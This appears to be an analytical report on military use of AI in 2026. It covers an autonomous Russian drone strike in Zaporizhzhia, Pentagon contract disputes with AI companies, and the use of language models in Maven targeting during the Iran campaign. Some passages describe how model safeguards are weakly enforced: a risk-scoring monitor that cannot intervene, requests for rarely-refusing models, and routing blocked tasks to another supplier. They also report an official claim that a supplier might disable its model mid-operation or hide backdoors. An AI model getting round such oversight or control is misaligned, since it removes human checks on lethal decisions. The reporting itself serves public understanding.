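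Because the strike is fictional, it can show how errors might spread but not how often they do. The army in the story also follows bad rules. It could require a human translator to check a message before treating it as an emergency, or forbid staff to confirm a score until they have read all the evidence. Human intelligence staff also pass on each other's mistakes, and Airwars' story has no all-human team for comparison. Airwars maintains that the technology is real and that advanced militaries use it, including in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. If that is right, the rules and the time allowed matter at least as much as the accuracy of any one program.

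Luke Moffett, who wrote the book *Algorithms of War*, makes this case on moral grounds in *Faster, not wiser* (2026). He fears that AI dehumanises civilians by reducing them to data points. His main example is Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly produced a database of about 37,000 potential human targets in Gaza. Staff using such a database may know nothing about a person beyond their calls, contacts and movements.

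Armies have long killed people they knew very little about, and an artillery crew firing at a map reference knows less about its victims than Lavender's users did. But those users were choosing individuals, which makes errors in the data more serious. Moffett thinks the use of AI in such decisions has so far been more controversial and deadlier than autonomous weapons. He mentions the US strike on a school in Minab, which officials blamed on outdated targeting data. He considers AI a tool and thinks people remain responsible for using it lawfully.

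### The attack on Zaporizhzhia

The best evidence for the warning about unsupervised weapons comes from Ukraine. On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. One exploded nearby and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. According to Moffett, they were running for shelter. On 24 August The New York Times reported that the drone had chosen its target without an operator. The Russian exile news site Meduza summarises the report and its evidence in *NYT* (2026).

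The drone was a Molniya, which had a camera but no antenna for communicating with an operator. It carried a Jetson Orin, a small civilian computer that Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars for use in robots and machine vision. As Ukrainian experts reconstruct it, the guidance worked in three steps:

1. Before launch, the operators loaded the computer with pictures of the terrain and set a course for a particular petrol station.
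2. In flight, the drone used those pictures to stay on course, so it needed no radio link.
3. Near the station, software searched the camera's view for objects of a kind that its developers had trained it to recognise, reportedly propane tanks, and chose one to attack.

This kind of software is much narrower than Grok: it learns from labelled pictures and then marks similar objects in new images. A program trained to find propane tanks doesn't detect the people beside them unless its developers have also trained it to find people and programmed a response. It also can't determine from a tank's appearance whether the tank serves an army or heats a school. Moffett argues that treating all fuel containers as targets is probably a war crime, even though the civilians who died were not the target. If he is right, more accurate recognition would not make the attack lawful, because people chose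 the wrong category of target.

The drone never reached the propane tanks because it failed to get round a building near the petrol station, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) reports that it hit a wall and scattered shrapnel. The immediate cause of the deaths was therefore a failure of flight, not software mistaking three people for the tanks. The drone had no radio link, so no pilot could watch live video and try to steer it round the building or turn it away from people. A pilot might still not have prevented the crash, since piloted drones hit walls too.

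Much of this rests on evidence from Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators, and Ukraine has an interest in presenting Russian weapons as reckless. Nvidia confirmed from the newspaper's photographs that the part was a Jetson Orin, but that doesn't show what the computer was doing. The missing antenna is good evidence that no one was steering the drone. But it could have been flying to a fixed point that someone chose in advance, which would make it more like a cheap cruise missile than a weapon that picks its own targets.

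Independent specialists could mostly settle which of these two possibilities is correct by examining the code. Ukrainian experts say that the computer was unencrypted and that its code showed which kinds of object the drone could recognise and attack. Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, each containing the Nvidia module, but the newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. It is likely, but not yet certain, that software chose the final target.

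Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, calls the attack the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system killed civilians. Moffett goes further and calls it the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians anywhere. Such weapons had probably killed people before. Toggweiler's article *Ukraine*, for the Swiss news site watson.ch, reports that a Ukrainian unit used autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers and destroy a lorry in a test two years before the story came out.

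The situation changed quickly. Nover's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* reported that in 2025 Bondar was trying to dispel the idea that "killer robots" were at work in Ukraine. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. Both seem to have described the war fairly at the time. But Ukraine says that Russia began testing fully autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia in May 2026.

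### What people still decide, and the problem of jamming

One reply to the warning is that people still make the most important decisions. In Zaporizhzhia, people chose the city, the petrol station and the moment of launch, and developers chose propane tanks as the object the software would look for. The software controlled only the last part of the flight. On this view, the attack shows what Russian commanders were willing to do, and they could have used a piloted drone just as well.

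The reply is right about responsibility. A commander who sends explosives to a petrol station in a city should not be able to blame the computer. It is weaker as an argument about control, because conditions at the target can change after launch. A bus may pull in, or people may run from one attack into the path of the next drone. An operator on the loop could call off the strike, but the people who launched this drone were out of the loop once it left. Automated air defences also run within limits that people set beforehand, but they look for fast objects in the sky, with far fewer bystanders than at a petrol station.

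People keep more control over an autonomous weapon when they set tighter limits on the area, the time and the type of target. Israel's Harpy searches for radar signals, and few civilians are near military radars. But a drone that searches a city for propane tanks by their shape will find many that have nothing to do with the war.

The other reply is that autonomy has a military advantage. Both sides in Ukraine jam the radio link between drones and their operators, and jamming doesn't stop a drone that needs no link. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) describes autonomous drones as part of a Russian effort to overcome Ukraine's skill in electronic warfare. These drones also send no signals, so radio detectors can't find them. Three days after the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, the outlet reported that Ukraine had for the first time confirmed shooting down one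 of the AI-equipped Molniyas, using gunfire.

Ukraine has the same incentive. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates that autonomous navigation makes a drone strike three or four times as likely to succeed. It says software can recognise a target from about one kilometre away in combat, up from 300 metres, and from two kilometres in ideal conditions. Ukraine is now testing drones in Crimea that select their own targets, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov. An article in the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media is titled *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, which is a fair question for a country fighting an invasion.

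Jamming is a strong reason to let a drone fly itself, but a weaker one for letting it choose what to hit. The gain that CSIS reports comes from navigation. Until recently, both armies used machine vision on a large scale only for the "last mile", where a pilot selects the target and the software keeps tracking it if the signal fails. This solves much of the jamming problem while leaving the choice of target to a person. Drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which Russia also uses, do the same because radio jamming doesn't affect the cable. But the pilot of a last-mile drone needs a working link until the target comes into view, and a fibre-optic drone can fly only as far as its cable allows. Autonomous target selection adds most where neither method reaches, such as deep behind the front, where civilians are also most likely to be living normal lives.

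Colonel Serhiy Minayev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defences, expects the technology to spread. "This is a risk for the whole world," he said, as quoted in dev.ua's *Autonomous Russian AI drone with NVIDIA chip killed three civilians in Zaporizhia*. His comparison with the film *Terminator* overstates the abilities of a drone that could not get past a building, but the hardware supports his point about the spread. Nvidia denies selling the computers in Russia and says it cannot track what resellers do with them. On 12 August, Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding one in a new Russian cruise missile, with markings that dated it to March 2025, well after the West had restricted such exports. Summers suggests that governments can ban a physical weapon more easily than a judgement hidden in a process, but a weapon built around a cheap civilian computer may be almost as hard to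 ban.

In August 2026 the United Nations and the International Committee of the Red Cross warned in a joint appeal, which Moffett quotes, that the world was close to "crossing a moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". This wording does not fit the Zaporizhzhia attack well, because the drone was looking for propane tanks. If the Ukrainian account is right, a machine killed three people without targeting any of them. A rule that covered only weapons aimed at people would have allowed the attack. Limits on where such weapons may operate and what objects they may seek could matter as much to civilians in a city as a ban on targeting humans. More than 70 states have since backed negotiations on a treaty.

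### Does Grok lead to autonomous weapons?

The two are largely separate technologies. Grok runs in data centres, while the Molniya's software runs on a computer small enough to fit in a cheap drone. Russia did not need a chatbot to build the Molniya, and the Pentagon could remove every language model from its networks without affecting such weapons. Fortune (2026) reports that the version of Grok on GenAI.mil is meant for everyday work.

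The classified networks are closer to the fighting, and the military also uses them for weapons development, according to Axios. The US Justice Department said in a court filing that the military used Grok in the strikes on Iran, according to Arroyo Diario's *El Pentágono utilizó la IA de Musk durante los ataques* (2026). The filing defended the gas turbines at an xAI data centre against an environmental lawsuit, so the government had a reason to stress Grok's military value. Even if the filing is accurate, it is evidence that a language model supported decisions, not that it controlled a weapon.

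Grok's maker has more direct ties to weapons. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that SpaceX and xAI had entered a Pentagon contest for voice-controlled drone swarms. Language models are well suited to part of that job, such as turning a spoken order into separate tasks for a dozen drones. Entering the contest doesn't show that Grok controls any drones, and voice control need not mean autonomy. If an officer says "strike that launcher" about a vehicle she has identified, the software is passing on her decision. But if she says "destroy any launchers on the ridge", the software has to identify the targets itself, which makes the swarm an autonomous weapon.

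Musk also has a formal role in planning future weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced Project Meridian, which Musk leads with Palmer Luckey, the founder of the drone maker Anduril, and the former politician Newt Gingrich. *El Pentágono le acaba de dar a Elon Musk 120 días* (Parolari, 2026) reports that they have 120 days to describe the next generation of battlefields and weapons. *Pentágono prepara nuevo comando de guerra autónoma* (Valdez, 2026) reports that on the same day Hegseth announced a new military command for autonomous systems, robotics, drones and AI. Musk is now advising the Pentagon on which weapons to pursue while his company sells it AI, although neither announcement makes Grok itself a weapon.

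Anthropic lost its place at the Pentagon partly because it refused to let Claude operate fully autonomous weapons, while xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard. If the Pentagon wanted to connect Grok to such a weapon, the limits would have to come from the law and its own policy rather than from xAI's contract.

The most likely way for Grok to contribute to an unsupervised strike is through the kill web. A language model in Maven could plausibly propose a target, other software could assign a drone to it, and the drone could find the target on its own after jamming cuts its link. Each part could count as decision support or as a weapon under human control, because an officer approves the strike partway through. That approval would be the only human decision between the first sensor and the explosion. As with Anduril's Altius drones, a change of orders and settings could be enough to remove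 it.

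## The Pentagon's answer: commanders decide and the law sets the limits

The Pentagon replies to these warnings that AI sorts information and makes recommendations, while commanders decide what to strike and answer for the result. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, gave that assurance on 11 March, in the second week of the campaign against Iran. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026) reported the military's position that humans make the final decisions.

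The Pentagon's case also covers who may restrict the software. On 27 February, Hegseth wrote on X that his department must have "full, unrestricted access" to Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose. He wrote that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would decide the future of the armed forces. The post appears in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit against the department.

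### Why officials want suppliers out of the decision

An officer who orders an unlawful strike can face a court martial, and voters can remove the government she serves but not the head of an AI company. A supplier also knows little about the operations it would restrict. Anthropic, for example, cannot see what the department's staff type into Claude.

Officials also have practical objections. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior administration official said that it was often unclear what counted as mass surveillance or a fully autonomous weapon. The official called it unworkable to negotiate each use with the company or have Claude unexpectedly block one. An air defence system that shoots down incoming missiles without human approval could count as a fully autonomous weapon, but few commanders would want a contract to stop them from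 using it.

Emil Michael said in a court declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time for permission to go beyond one of the company's limits. This is the most persuasive detail in the official case, because nobody would want to make that call during a missile attack. But the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions, and the company had no technical way to enforce its limits.

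Some critics of military AI agree with part of this argument. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) quotes Heidy Khlaaf, the chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, who worries that private companies now make wartime decisions that are "ultimately state obligations". She says these include both targeting recommendations and the safeguards that limit a military's use of AI.

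These are good reasons for a government to buy its AI elsewhere, as the court agreed it was free to do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the department makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. His objection to autonomous weapons was largely technical, since he thought Claude too unreliable for a task in which mistakes could be so grave. An engine manufacturer makes a similar judgment when it won't certify an engine for extreme heat, and this doesn't interfere with military command. The limit on surveillance was closer to a political choice. Anthropic argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. In a democracy, filling such a gap is mainly the job of legislators.

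### The January strategy

Hegseth's AI strategy, which the Department of War (2026) issued as a memorandum on 9 January, is the fullest statement of what the department wants from AI. It sets up seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each with a single leader who reports progress every month and has six months to produce a first demonstration.

Three of them concern fighting. Agent Network is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Swarm Forge pairs elite military units with technology companies to find and test new ways of fighting with and against AI. The Department of War's *Release of the War Department’s AI Acceleration Strategy* lists "AI-powered swarms" among the planned developments, though the memorandum's description of Swarm Forge doesn't mention drones. Ender's Foundry is for simulations.

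The two intelligence projects are Open Arsenal, which is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years", and Project Grant, which would replace fixed deterrent postures with changing pressure on an opponent. The last two, GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents, are mainly for office work, though the memorandum calls for GenAI.mil's models to be available at all classification levels.

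Agent Network is the hardest to fit into the official account of AI that sorts and recommends. In the case of the missile truck, an agent could call up a second drone, compare the aircraft within reach and draft the order to strike. If an officer has to approve that order, the agent is still decision support, even though it has already made several smaller choices, such as which area to leave unwatched. The memorandum does not specify which of these steps would need a person's approval, so "kill chain execution" could mean anything from filling in forms faster to sending the strike order.

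Swarms create a similar problem because one operator can approve a single drone's target, but probably not fifty targets in a minute. Commanders would have to approve targets in groups, set limits and let the drones choose within them, or accept a slower attack. The strategy does not specify which of these they should do.

The memorandum is much more specific about speed. The department's AI office must arrange for users to get suppliers' latest models within 30 days of public release, and this becomes a "primary procurement criterion". Grok reached the unclassified portal more than seven months after Hegseth's announcement. The memorandum also requires measurements of how fast the projects deploy AI, how much people use it and what it does for the mission. It treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than "the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well a model does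 what people intend.

A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly may waive any requirement not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is departmental policy, so on a literal reading the board could waive parts of it, though the memorandum never mentions the directive or suggests a plan to do so. The memorandum also calls for removing "blockers" in testing and certification, but the wording is unclear and could mean either clearing the queue for tests or doing fewer of them.

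Defense One noted that the strategy doesn't address the ethical use of AI and leaves out the department's own AI ethics principles. It also doesn't mention human judgment over the use of force or harm to civilians. It doesn't repeal any existing rules on these subjects, and a six-page memorandum about speed need not repeat every policy in force. But the passage headed "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", where a reader would expect to find these subjects, bans models with "ideological 'tuning'" and calls for models without usage policies that might limit lawful military work. It also requires the AI office to bring existing AI guidance into line with the memorandum. Defense One warned that, as a result, commanders could interpret human control differently or might even choose to ignore it.

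The same passage contains the order that led to the break with Anthropic. It required the under secretary for acquisition to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. Negotiators and news reports usually call this standard "all lawful use".

### The three answers

xAI accepted the standard in February. Anthropic and the department had been arguing about it since the autumn of 2025, when they began discussing Claude's place on GenAI.mil. Anthropic's rules for military users were already looser than its commercial ones, and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. During the talks the company agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions. It kept two, on "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare".

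On 24 February Amodei met Hegseth, who praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". Hegseth nonetheless gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

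OpenAI signed an agreement for classified networks on the day of the deadline. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the deal "definitely rushed". OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) announced three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. These are at least as broad as Anthropic's two, but the contract language that OpenAI published beside them is narrower.

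It allows the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes". It prohibits using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Another clause keeps the system from taking over other high-stakes decisions if the same rules require a person to approve them. Both clauses only restate existing duties to involve a person, and US policy does not require a human in the loop.

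The differences are easier to see in particular cases. The table is based on contract wording that the companies or the court have made public, and leaves out what each company has said it would like to prevent.

| Use | xAI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model ranks missile launchers and an officer approves each strike | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A model picks targets and sends drones to hit them without anyone's approval | Allowed if lawful | Forbidden | Forbidden only if law or policy requires human control |
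| A model plans an attack in which drones choose their own targets within an area that an officer has set | Allowed if lawful | Unclear | Forbidden only if law or policy requires human control |
| A model searches commercially bought personal data to monitor Americans on a large scale | Allowed if lawful | Forbidden | Forbidden if deliberate |

All three companies allow the first case, which is closest to how officials describe the use of AI in Iran. The public dispute was about weapons that act alone, and it did not limit software that shapes the choices an officer sees. Even if Anthropic had won every point, Claude could still have ranked a thousand targets a day for people to approve.

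In the third case, whether Anthropic's ban applies depends on its wording. Using drones that pick their own targets looks like autonomous warfare, but the language model only wrote the plan, and other software selected the targets. The official's complaint to Axios about unclear boundaries was reasonable. A better clause would list the functions the model may not perform, such as issuing a strike order that no person has approved.

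The fourth case led to a quick change in OpenAI's contract. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital-rights group, told Fortune (2026) that the government may lawfully buy information about Americans from data brokers. If AI then analyses enough of it, the result may amount to mass surveillance that no law forbids. OpenAI's original clause banned only "unconstrained" monitoring of private information. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that after a backlash, the company and the Pentagon agreed to tighten it. The version OpenAI published on 2 March bans deliberate surveillance of Americans, expressly including surveillance that uses commercially bought data. The change shows that the Pentagon would accept a limit beyond "lawful" if a supplier presented it as a clarification. The clause still leaves room for accidental surveillance, which was one of Anthropic's worries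 about Claude.

### Who could enforce the clauses

Anthropic's limits had the broader wording on weapons, but the company had little means of enforcing them. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the limits were purely contractual. The version of Claude for national security users had a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but the monitor couldn't intervene. Anthropic couldn't see the scores, so it might never have known if an officer had broken the rules.

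OpenAI says its agreement is easier to enforce. Its models run only in the cloud, with safety software it controls, and its engineers and safety researchers with security clearances stay involved. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself, which the agreement doesn't allow. This restricts a drone that has lost its radio link, since it could no longer reach the cloud. It restricts a kill web much less, in which a model in a data centre could choose a target and pass it to a drone that finds its own way there.

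The contracts are largely secret. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) is based on more than 400 pages that the news site obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The pages cover the July 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and later amendments. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February allows the company to send engineers to combatant commands and includes a section called "System Oversight" that the government blacked out completely. The papers released for xAI and Google have no such section. This doesn't prove that xAI's classified work lacks oversight, because The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' contracts for classified networks.

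All four companies had agreed to help refine models for areas including "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, thinks this casts doubt on the limits that Anthropic and OpenAI later defended. The phrase is broad enough to cover a supply drone or a mine-clearing robot, so it is weak evidence that either company agreed to build weapons that choose their own targets. There is better evidence for her claim that the companies worked much more closely with the military than the public knew. They were to take part in tabletop exercises, receive briefings on missions and advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy.

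One document describes special OpenAI models for national security with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would seldom refuse a request. OpenAI says this was the department's draft, and that it rejected the wording, which isn't in the final contract. A government lawyer first told The Intercept that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the statement. Even by OpenAI's account, the department asked for such models. The request is consistent with the official complaint that Claude blocked uses unexpectedly, and it concerns the same safety software that OpenAI offers as its main protection.

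A model that refuses too often would be a poor military tool. The Intercept found that the public version of ChatGPT wouldn't help prioritise targets for drone strikes, which is a large part of what Maven's users do. The armed forces therefore can't use these models for targeting without loosening some of their restrictions. But refusals are also one of the few safeguards that work without anyone reading a classified log.

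### Anthropic in two courts

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth posted the same day that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally declared the firm a supply chain risk, using a power Congress had created in 2010 to keep adversaries from sabotaging military computer systems. Anthropic is an American company, and the department had given it a Top Secret clearance.

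Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of an operation, and that the model could contain hidden "backdoors". He also cited the company's limits, its supposed wish for an "approval role" and its hostility in the press.

Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. On 27 August, a judge in California ruled for the company on almost every claim, finding that the government had unlawfully punished it for criticising official policy. Anthropic had shown, and the government did not dispute, that it could not reach, change or switch off a model once the department had installed it. The government had retreated from its backdoor theory and now relied mainly on a lack of trust. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael was still trading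 contract drafts with Amodei and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite conclusion under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the department's systems posed a risk covered by the law. In April the court had declined to suspend the exclusion while the case went on. In that order, reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), it called Anthropic's refusal to permit the two uses the "impetus" for Hegseth's decision. The department's reasons in this case also came largely from a memorandum by Michael.

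The majority has a reasonable case. Tests can't reveal everything a large language model might do, and the next version could behave differently from the last, so a buyer has to place some trust in the people who trained it. But that applies to every supplier, and in the California case the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. If so, removing Claude still leaves the commanders who answer for strikes relying on other black boxes.

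On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A bipartisan group of former officials supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", according to Vincent's October report for DefenseScoop. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. The case is about how the government may treat a supplier, so the court's decision won't settle how much of a strike a person has to decide.

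### From one supplier to eight

The department had meanwhile reduced its need for any one company. On 17 March, while Claude was in use in the Iran campaign, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to begin replacing it, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Michael told reporters, including Vincent, that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models by 10 September and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. The department's 180-day deadline for removing Claude had passed a few days before 10 September.

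The eight companies in the agreements of 1 May include OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia. SiliconANGLE (2026) found it unclear which products the agreements covered, since Nvidia, for instance, is best known for chips but also publishes language models. The department's announcement used the phrase "lawful operational use". The Decoder presumed that the other seven companies had accepted the same terms as OpenAI, but the terms could differ. xAI, now part of SpaceX, had accepted all lawful use, with no published equivalent of OpenAI's extra clauses.

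Michael thinks the Pentagon was wrong to rely on one model, regardless of its quarrel with Anthropic, because the leading model may change from month to month. Buying from several suppliers is sensible, and it also protects commanders from losing a tool in the middle of a war. But it weakens any one company's limits as a safeguard. If OpenAI's safety software blocked a task, staff with access to another supplier's model could try that one instead.

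### What "lawful" leaves open

A lawful-use standard does forbid some uses. The law of war bans attacks aimed at civilians, so if Moffett is right about the propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia, that attack would have been illegal whatever software the drone carried. A supplier that relies on the law is relying on substantive rules that military lawyers are employed to apply.

The law is much less specific about how a person must reach a decision. Suppose one officer studies the missile truck for ten minutes and asks for a second drone, while another accepts the software's label in fifteen seconds. Both must take feasible precautions under the law of war, but it doesn't specify a minimum time or a list of checks. If the truck is a launcher and no civilians are near it, both strikes may well be lawful. The official statement that a human made the final call would be true of both strikes, although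 the second officer controlled very little.

The claim that elected government sets the limits is also incomplete, because the main US standard for autonomous weapons, "appropriate levels of human judgment", comes from a Pentagon directive that the department can rewrite without a vote in Congress. The same department buys the software and makes the first assessment of whether a use is lawful, often on networks that outsiders can't see.

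OpenAI says it has guarded against a change of policy, because its contract refers to the rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today". The published text only partly supports this. The sentence that requires testing cites Directive 3000.09 by its date, 25 January 2023, but the sentence about human control refers only to "Department policy", with no date. Unless an unpublished clause ties that phrase to current policy, a new policy that required less human control could allow more uses of ChatGPT. Under xAI's terms, Grok could clearly be used for anything the new policy and the law allowed.

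## What Grok and Claude did in the strikes on Iran

Operation Epic Fury began on 28 February 2026, five days after the news that xAI would let the Pentagon use Grok in classified systems and one day after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Newspapers soon linked Claude to the first day's targets, and in June a Pentagon official, under oath, linked Grok to strikes on 2,000 targets. Neither the Pentagon nor the companies have published a detailed account of what staff asked either model to do, so the best available evidence is the design of Maven, the wording of a court filing and the order of events.

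### Where a language model fits in Maven

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March that Maven lets staff identify a target, plan an attack and carry it out "all from one system". The work used to take eight or nine systems, and people moved detections between them by hand. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalled that analysts once spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

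CSIS describes the software partly from unpublished Palantir documents. Its description suggests where a language model would fit in the case of the missile truck. After accepting the yellow box, an analyst can ask an assistant built on a language model about the detections or give it documents to read. The assistant can point out patterns and propose courses of action. A recommendation algorithm then ranks the aircraft and weapons that could carry out the strike, and a user chooses from them and gives the order.

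The assistant comes from the separate layer of Palantir software that lets Maven use models from different suppliers. One tool, Maven Threads, works on documents that users upload. Maven Agent Studio gives assistants access to an organisation's own information and tools, and Maven Logic lets staff build new functions without writing code. In a 2023 demonstration of features Palantir planned to build, an analyst asked an assistant about battlefield conditions, received several courses of action and moved one forward from the same screen. In March 2026 Palantir published an example in which detections from a drone's sensors went into Maven, and an assistant used them to recommend next steps.

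CSIS does not list ranking weapons among the language model's functions. On the morning of 28 February, Maven could presumably still have drawn boxes round vehicles and ranked the missiles within reach even if staff had switched off all its language models. It could therefore have helped to plan a strike without using Claude or Grok.

A language model can also support a war without being involved in targeting. Maven has a tool that uses a language model and a library of policies to help staff decide which intelligence they may share with allies. CSIS thinks the government may also have used Claude to write or test Maven's code, though nobody has confirmed this. "Claude was used in the strikes" could refer to any of these jobs, which differ greatly in how much they influence who is attacked.

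The assistant's answers also depend on the records it can search. If an officer asks which of a hundred military buildings stand close to a school, and the database lists a school as a barracks, the assistant may give a clear, confident and wrong answer even though the model has worked as designed.

### Counting the strikes

Almost all the public figures for the campaign come from the US military. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports Central Command's early counts, and Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* (2026) reports later ones. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites Pentagon data for the whole campaign. Stanley gave Congress a similar total on 14 May in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026).

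| Period | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | About 1,000 | Targets hit | Bloomberg |
| To 5 March | More than 2,000 | Targets hit | Bloomberg |
| 38 days | 13,000 | Strikes | Kane and Chaudhry |
| To 9 April | More than 13,000 | Targets hit | Vision of Humanity |
| "In just weeks", as of 14 May | Upwards of 13,000 | Targets hit | Stanley |

A large base may need several strikes, so the number of strikes can differ from the number of targets, but the military treats the two as nearly equal in its totals. The 13,000 strikes over 38 days averaged about 340 a day, a third of the number on the first day. An attacker can list fixed sites long before a war, so the high first-day figure is weak evidence of how quickly software could find new targets once the fighting had started.

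Two comparisons with earlier US capabilities appear to conflict. Admiral Brad Cooper called the effort nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. CSIS describes 1,000 targets in a day as ten times what was possible before Maven. But Maven did not exist in 2003, so if Cooper's comparison is right, the US managed about half this scale without it. CSIS may have meant a different kind of targeting, or targeting with the same number of staff, but it doesn't explain the tenfold figure.

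Some larger figures are for targets that the software proposed. The Debrief quotes an analysis by Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett, which says Central Command claimed to be generating 1,000 targets an hour. Kane and Chaudhry cite a book on Project Maven for a rate of 5,000 a day. The two rates differ, but both are well above the number of targets that US forces hit on the first day. At such rates, a campaign is limited by the supply of weapons and the time people take to decide, rather than by how fast targets can be found. Of these two limits, only the time people take to decide protects anyone from a bad recommendation.

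Stanley's testimony also shows how heavily the military relied on Maven. He reported that its users had quadrupled to more than 50,000 and that daily AI data consumption had grown eightfold. If the rise in users happened during the campaign, as he implied, about three-quarters of them were new to the software. He credited Maven and the War Data Platform, the department's system for supplying operational data, with cutting targeting times "from days into seconds". Elsewhere in the statement, he wrote that the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region had fallen from weeks to hours. These may be different tasks, but he did not define either one.

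None of this testimony mentions Grok, Claude or any other language model by name.

### Stanley's sworn statement about Grok

A month later Stanley described Grok as prominent in the same campaign, this time for a court case about air pollution. The NAACP, a US civil rights organisation, had sued xAI in April for running gas turbines in Mississippi without permits to power data centres that support Grok. It asked the court to stop xAI from using the turbines until the company had permits, and to impose penalties of $124,426 for each day of violation.

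On 15 June the government asked to join the case and have it dismissed. The Department of Justice's *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) argued that cutting off Grok's power would threaten national security, and attached a declaration by Stanley. He described Grok as one of only four proprietary models advanced enough for national security work, and one of three that could support critical operations on Secret and Top Secret networks. The department uses a version called the Grok Gov Model.

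In his most quoted sentence, as The Debrief reproduces it, Stanley used Iran as an example of how the department uses the Grok Gov Model. He wrote that "MSS frontier workflows enabled U.S. forces" (MSS is the Maven Smart System) to use more than 2,000 munitions on 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours. He presented this as proof that the Grok model had brought "greatly increased operational efficiency."

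So Stanley credited Maven with enabling the strikes and Grok with making the work more efficient. In their memorandum, the Justice Department's lawyers instead wrote that Grok, "through the Department's Maven Smart Systems", had enabled the strikes, and joined those words to the rest of Stanley's sentence. They also presented the strikes as an example of features that no other leading model has, whereas Stanley had offered them as an example of Grok's uses. Stanley's words don't support the lawyers' much stronger claim.

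News reports differ in the same way. L'Orient Today's *Elon Musk's Grok was used in strikes on Iran* (2026), an AFP story, credits Maven in its main text, but a line above the story refers to "Grok's Maven Smart Systems", as if the program belonged to Musk. Common Dreams says the Grok model enabled the strikes. The Debrief quotes Stanley's full sentence but also says that Grok fired the missiles, which the sentence does not support.

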